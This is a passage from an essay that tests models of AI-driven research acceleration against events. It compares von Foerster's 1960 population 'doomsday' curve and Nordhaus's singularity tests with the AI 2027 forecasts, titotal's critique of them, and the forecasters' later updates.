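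Typical answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. ClawdBytes' *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Tech Worker Productivity* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports a median threefold gain in speed and a value figure of 1.3 for a year earlier. If the capability index rose by 15 points over that year, value rose by 0.5% to 3% per point. Even this may be too high, because developers in the 2025 experiment overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

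Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* uses records of work instead. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That is twice the gain Anthropic's staff reported and at least four times the gain in value METR's respondents reported. Lines of code are easy to count, but AI can write longer programs than a person would for the same task, and more code doesn't mean proportionately more research.

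The essay also tested judgment by comparing how well Claude and human researchers chose what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Judgment bears more directly on the feedback loop than coding does, because poorly chosen experiments waste scarce computing power. But a win rate doesn't show how much better the winning choices were.

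In companies' own evaluations, AI models working alone generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues see no way to put such results on a common scale, and none of the results can be converted into a percentage of research effort per index point.

### What companies could publish and test

Much of this uncertainty concerns numbers that AI companies already have. Figures for the training compute of recent models, including the later stages of training, would help outsiders distinguish threefold progress from tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish their total research spending, a breakdown of it, and a price index for research inputs. Spending alone understates growth in research effort because computing gets cheaper. If a company's budget triples while the average price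 of its inputs falls by 20%, its research effort has grown 3.75-fold.

Anthropic has some of the data needed to model partial automation. Its staff sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the working time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. Tadepalli could not use the results because Anthropic published only overall shares. If Anthropic released the list with its ratings and repeated the exercise every few months, modelers could see how fast the human share of the work is shrinking without having to estimate it from time horizons.

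Other quantities require experiments. A company could measure how well thinking substitutes for computing power by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AIs as the researchers instead of people. They also propose surveying research managers about doubling the staff, the computing power or both, which would be cheaper still.

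Suppose the managers' three answers are gains of 20%, 40% and 68%. The first two multiply to give the third (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68), as they should if the elasticity of substitution is 1. The answers also imply a *λ* of about 0.75 and a weight of about two-thirds on computing power. Answers of 5%, 10% and 68% would instead imply that neither input is much use without more of the other, so a large increase in AI researchers would soon be limited by the computing power available for experiments. These answers would still be opinions, but they would come from people who make such trade-offs every week.

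The most useful trial would measure the effect of capability itself. A company could randomly assign older and newer models to its research teams and compare their progress. Neighbouring versions would be a poor choice, because a 15% difference would be too small to detect with as much noise as METR's experiment had. With models ten points apart, the threshold corresponds to a nearly fivefold difference in research effort, which even a small trial might detect. Teams assigned the weaker model would have to use it for weeks, and METR's experience suggests that many would refuse.

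## Checking models against what happened

Accurate parameters don't help much if the equation has the wrong form, and the best way to check the form is to compare the model's predictions with later events. Most models of an intelligence explosion are too new to check this way. But an older model of world population predicted a singularity in November 2026, and that date has passed.

### A population due to become infinite

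In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

*N* is the population and *t* is the year. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, when *N* becomes infinite. The curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains. A doubling that starts in 1960 takes about 33 years, and one that starts in 2016 takes about five and a half. The curve solves the power-law growth equation with an exponent *p* of 2.01, nearly the same as in Bostrom's explosive case.

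Von Foerster and his colleagues tried this curve because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. In most species, a larger population means more competition, which slows growth. In *News just in*, the mathematician Hart (2026) gives a simpler explanation of why people differ from bacteria, which is that people can think.

The typical error of the fit was about 7% over nearly two thousand years. The curve also did well on data from after the paper came out. As late as 1987, the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

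| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

A historian quoted by Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the model began to fail in about 1993. The world population was about 8.3 billion in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

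The growth rate had diverged from the model much earlier. In the model it keeps rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. The population stayed close to the curve for another two decades because it had been growing faster than the formula required and was already above the curve. Anyone who checked only the totals would therefore have judged the model accurate about twenty years after its central claim, that growth keeps speeding up, had stopped being true.

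The exact day, 13 November, was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper's real estimate was 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. That range isn't useful, because it shows only how precisely the data determine the date if the curve is a hyperbola. Even the date was less certain than it looked, since *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post, finds that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17.

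Most of the change that a singularity model predicts comes after the data end. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, which is true in years. But the population had doubled only four or five times since the time of Christ, and their model required it to double infinitely many times in the 68 years left before the singularity.

### What drove the curve and what broke it

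The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the hyperbola in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It has three steps:

1. Anyone may have a useful idea, and everyone can then use it. The percentage growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.
2. While most people live near subsistence, better technology feeds more people instead of making them richer. Population therefore grows in step with technology.
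3. So the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population. This gives d*N*/d*t* = *c* · *N*², whose solution is a hyperbola.

Kremer also tested the mechanism on evidence he had not used in the fit. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have ended up with better technology. By about 1500 the ranking matched this prediction, with the Old World first and Tasmania near the bottom. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides size. Still, this supports the theory better than another good fit would, because the ranking could easily have come out differently.

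The second step failed. Once technology improved faster than populations could grow, incomes rose, and richer families chose to have fewer children. In Kremer's full model, population growth first rises with income, then falls as income rises further. Von Foerster's equation has no variable for income, so nothing in it could slow population growth.

Fully automated AI research has the same structure as Kremer's mechanism, with software in place of people. Hyperbolic population growth ended when people chose to have smaller families, and that change has no obvious counterpart in AI systems. However, limited computing power for experiments might slow growth in a similar way, and a model's good fit to past data wouldn't reveal that limit.

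Von Foerster seems to have expected the curve to fail. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he didn't believe in literal infinity. The complex-systems researcher Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) as a tongue-in-cheek call to do something about population growth. Von Foerster's paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for the number of people. Families ended up limiting their own size, and there is little reason to think the paper influenced many of them.

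### Looking for early signs in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what else should already be changing if computers and software were about to make economic growth explode. This check doesn't rely on fitting a curve to growth and extending it.

If information technology can replace labour easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1), several trends should appear in national statistics well before the explosion. Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Capital should take a rising share of income and grow faster than output, and information technology should make up a rising share of capital. Consumers should spend more of their money on the goods whose production improves fastest.

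Most of these signs were missing. Productivity growth had not accelerated, and spending had moved towards services that improve slowly. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that Nordhaus estimated a singularity was about a century away if those trends continued.

His data predate the wide use of large language models. The productivity test would probably still fail, because few executives report any effect of AI on their firms' productivity. But these tests are suited to an explosion that spreads through the whole economy. One that began with software research inside a few companies could be far along before it changed any national statistic, so a negative result is only weak evidence against that kind of explosion.

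### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, together with a model of when AI would automate coding. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was 2028, and other team members had later medians. The scenario was therefore not the group's central forecast, and a slower outcome would not by itself prove the group wrong.

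The model's target was a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extended METR's time horizons, at the 80% success level. The horizon started at 15 minutes, with a doubling time of four and a half months. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a horizon of ten years, and another set it at six weeks. They gave roughly 40% to 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

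A computational physicist who writes as titotal took the model apart in a long forum post (titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*). The main objection was to the shape of that curve. The doubling times form a shrinking geometric series, so *n* doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months

This cannot exceed 45 months, however many doublings the threshold requires. The table shows the results, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out the model's additional speed-up from AI helping with research.

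| Starting horizon | Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last column, an AI system that can do almost nothing becomes a superhuman coder only eight months later than one that can do 15 minutes of work.

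The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that a lower starting horizon requires a longer first doubling time, because if doublings get easier as AI improves, they must have been harder when it was worse. This is right, and it answers the objection about starting from nanoseconds. On the same curve, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling and more than 160 years for its horizon to reach infinity.

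A narrower version of the objection holds. With the starting values the forecasters used, the shape of the curve guarantees a superhuman coder within 45 months. That limit depends on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, a figure the original model held fixed in every run. At 5%, the limit would be 90 months.

The reply also defended the curve's shape. The time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such a system needs only a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. That seems correct, but the faster growth could start next year or only after the horizon has reached a century. Lifland's rough estimates of how hard each doubling would be suggested that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. He kept it because he had found no better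 curve that was equally simple, and he thought faster-than-exponential growth deserved more weight than the original 45%.

### Running the model backwards

Titotal also ran the model backward in time. It implied that AI had sped up research by about two-thirds since 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated 3% to 30%.

The cause was a bug in how the code calculated AI's effect on the speed of research, which was supposed to rise from 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times with a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these two multipliers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the *gains*, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The mistake made the multiplier too high between the two endpoints and pushed it below 1 in the past, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down. Fixing it delayed the median date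 by nine months.

After further corrections, some from another critic, the median with Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid both critics $500 and called corrections of this size normal in a young field. If so, the published range of dates should have been wide enough to allow for them.

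Two more of titotal's findings matter for checking a forecast. The write-up of the second, more elaborate method included a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the code instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Also, a graph that members of the team had shared as the *AI 2027* prediction did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative. New AI systems that landed on the graph's line therefore did not test the model, even though they seemed to confirm it.

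### How the curves have done since

Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 data points then available. They fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project said it liked this part of Titotal's critique.

Twenty months of new data allow a rough check. METR's horizon for 50% success was about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. The three curves in the table start at one hour and run to the end of 2027.

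| Doubling time | November 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, the long-run trend in 2025 | 7 hours | 26 hours |
| 4.5 months | 22 hours | 160 hours |
| 4.5 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | 48 hours | 6,000 hours |

Titotal had advised using the long-run trend because the recent speed-up might have been a blip. It was not a blip, so the forecasters were right on this point. Their disputed curve did less well, since the 27-hour result is closer to what steady 4.5-month doubling predicts. But the two faster curves still differ by little more than a factor of two, well within the uncertainty of METR's estimates, and METR has changed its tasks since 2025. By the end of 2027 the same curves differ by a factor of nearly 40. That would settle the matter, but nobody has tasks long enough to measure it, as they might need to take 6,000 hours, or three years of work.

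### A rebuilt model and another surprise

The AI Futures Project released a new model around the start of 2026. Its first milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029, and by April he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

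In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In their simple version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, which he considered roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

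This design is better than the original because the uplift at the endpoint is easier to guess than the time horizon, and nothing in the model has to become infinite. Kokotajlo was also somewhat reassured that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. This agreement deserves less weight because he chose the parameters for all three, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously confirming what they already believed.

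The August update also compared *AI 2027* with what had happened, and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario was right about coding automation in early 2026. It was wrong about how much the public would care about AI, and it wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by the middle of that year.

An average like this can hide a poor result on uplift, which matters most because the feedback loop depends on it. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts of an earlier 65% grade, critics pointed out that the scenario's estimate of uplift, the part furthest behind, had come only 17% true, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. Someone replying for the forecasters noted that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue and construction, however, only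 show how fast the industry is growing.

Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led to the opposite conclusion. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration there. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which were the most aggressive.

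They changed their forecasts sharply. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI, would arrive before 2029. In the update, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

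Some of their reasons don't depend on the model that had just failed. Extrapolating linearly from the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gives a date in the second half of 2027, and so does extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. Extrapolating from the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028. None of these extrapolations assumes further acceleration.

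The group also "filtered" its old model by keeping only the runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. Those runs have a median date of February 2027, which is the least trustworthy number here. When an event happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the cause may be chance or a fault in the model. Filtering assumes it was chance. If the equations are wrong, the remaining runs are those whose extreme parameters happen to compensate for the error, and there is no reason to expect them to keep doing so. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

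A third possibility is that the measurement is inaccurate. If the pace was 1.3 times the historical one, the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of little more than 1.2 times. The estimates put uplift far behind the scenario in August and five months ahead of it in November, so either uplift jumped or one of the estimates was poor. The November forecast is a reasonable response to alarming evidence, but it relies heavily on one report about one company.

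### How a model and the world come apart

Von Foerster's curve and the AI forecasts went wrong in several ways, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes the *functional form* is wrong. No value of the 10% parameter could have made the original *AI 2027* curve level off or become exponential, just as changing the date could not have fixed the hyperbola. In that case, more data narrows the error bars without moving them closer to the true value. The remedy is to run at least one other equation that fits the data equally well and report the results of each.

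A *missing variable* is harder to notice because it may not matter until late. Income hardly affected world population growth for most of the two thousand years in von Foerster's data. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time needed to retrain AI systems, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which would shorten the later stages, and it treats data only as part of algorithmic progress.

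*Parameters* can be badly estimated, or they can change. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts how Davidson's 2023 model added recursive self-improvement to an older forecast and moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting some badly wrong parameter estimates in that model moves the date from around 2040 to around 2030, about as large a shift as adding recursive self-improvement made. The doubling time of METR's time horizons is a parameter that changed.

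A forecast can also fail because *people react*. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that parents would have fewer children, which they did. Lifland and colleagues want their forecast to change what people do, since they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier AI development. If the warning works, the prediction will look wrong afterwards. That is a good reason to forecast what happens without a slowdown, as the group has done since August, but it also gives the forecasters an excuse if the date passes uneventfully. They should define in advance what would count as a slowdown.

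### Observations that would count against a model

A good fit to past data is weak support for a model because many curves can fit the same data, and the modeller has usually seen the data before choosing the equation. Finite data also cannot establish a singularity. Successful prediction is better evidence when rival models predict different results. Von Foerster's curve predicted world population well for thirty years, but over that period a hyperbola nearly coincides with many curves that have no singularity.

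The growth rate is the most informative quantity for checking a model of self-sustaining acceleration, after adjusting for added staff and chips, which can produce fast progress without any self-amplification. If the adjusted rate stops rising while AI does more and more of the research, that is strong evidence against the model, even if capability is still on the predicted line. If Anthropic's pace keeps climbing through 2027 while its staff and computing power grow no faster than before, a sceptic's model in which bottlenecks already cancel AI's contribution is wrong.

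The November forecast is unusually easy to check because half of the filtered runs have a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. If leading companies still depend on human researchers that summer, the filtered model will have done badly, though the simpler extrapolations will not yet have failed. If they still do at the end of 2028, with no deliberate slowdown, nearly every forecast in the update will have been too fast. METR could repeat its assessment of Anthropic before then. A second estimate near 1.2 would remove most of the reason for the revision, and one well above 1.7 would be hard to explain without a feedback loop.
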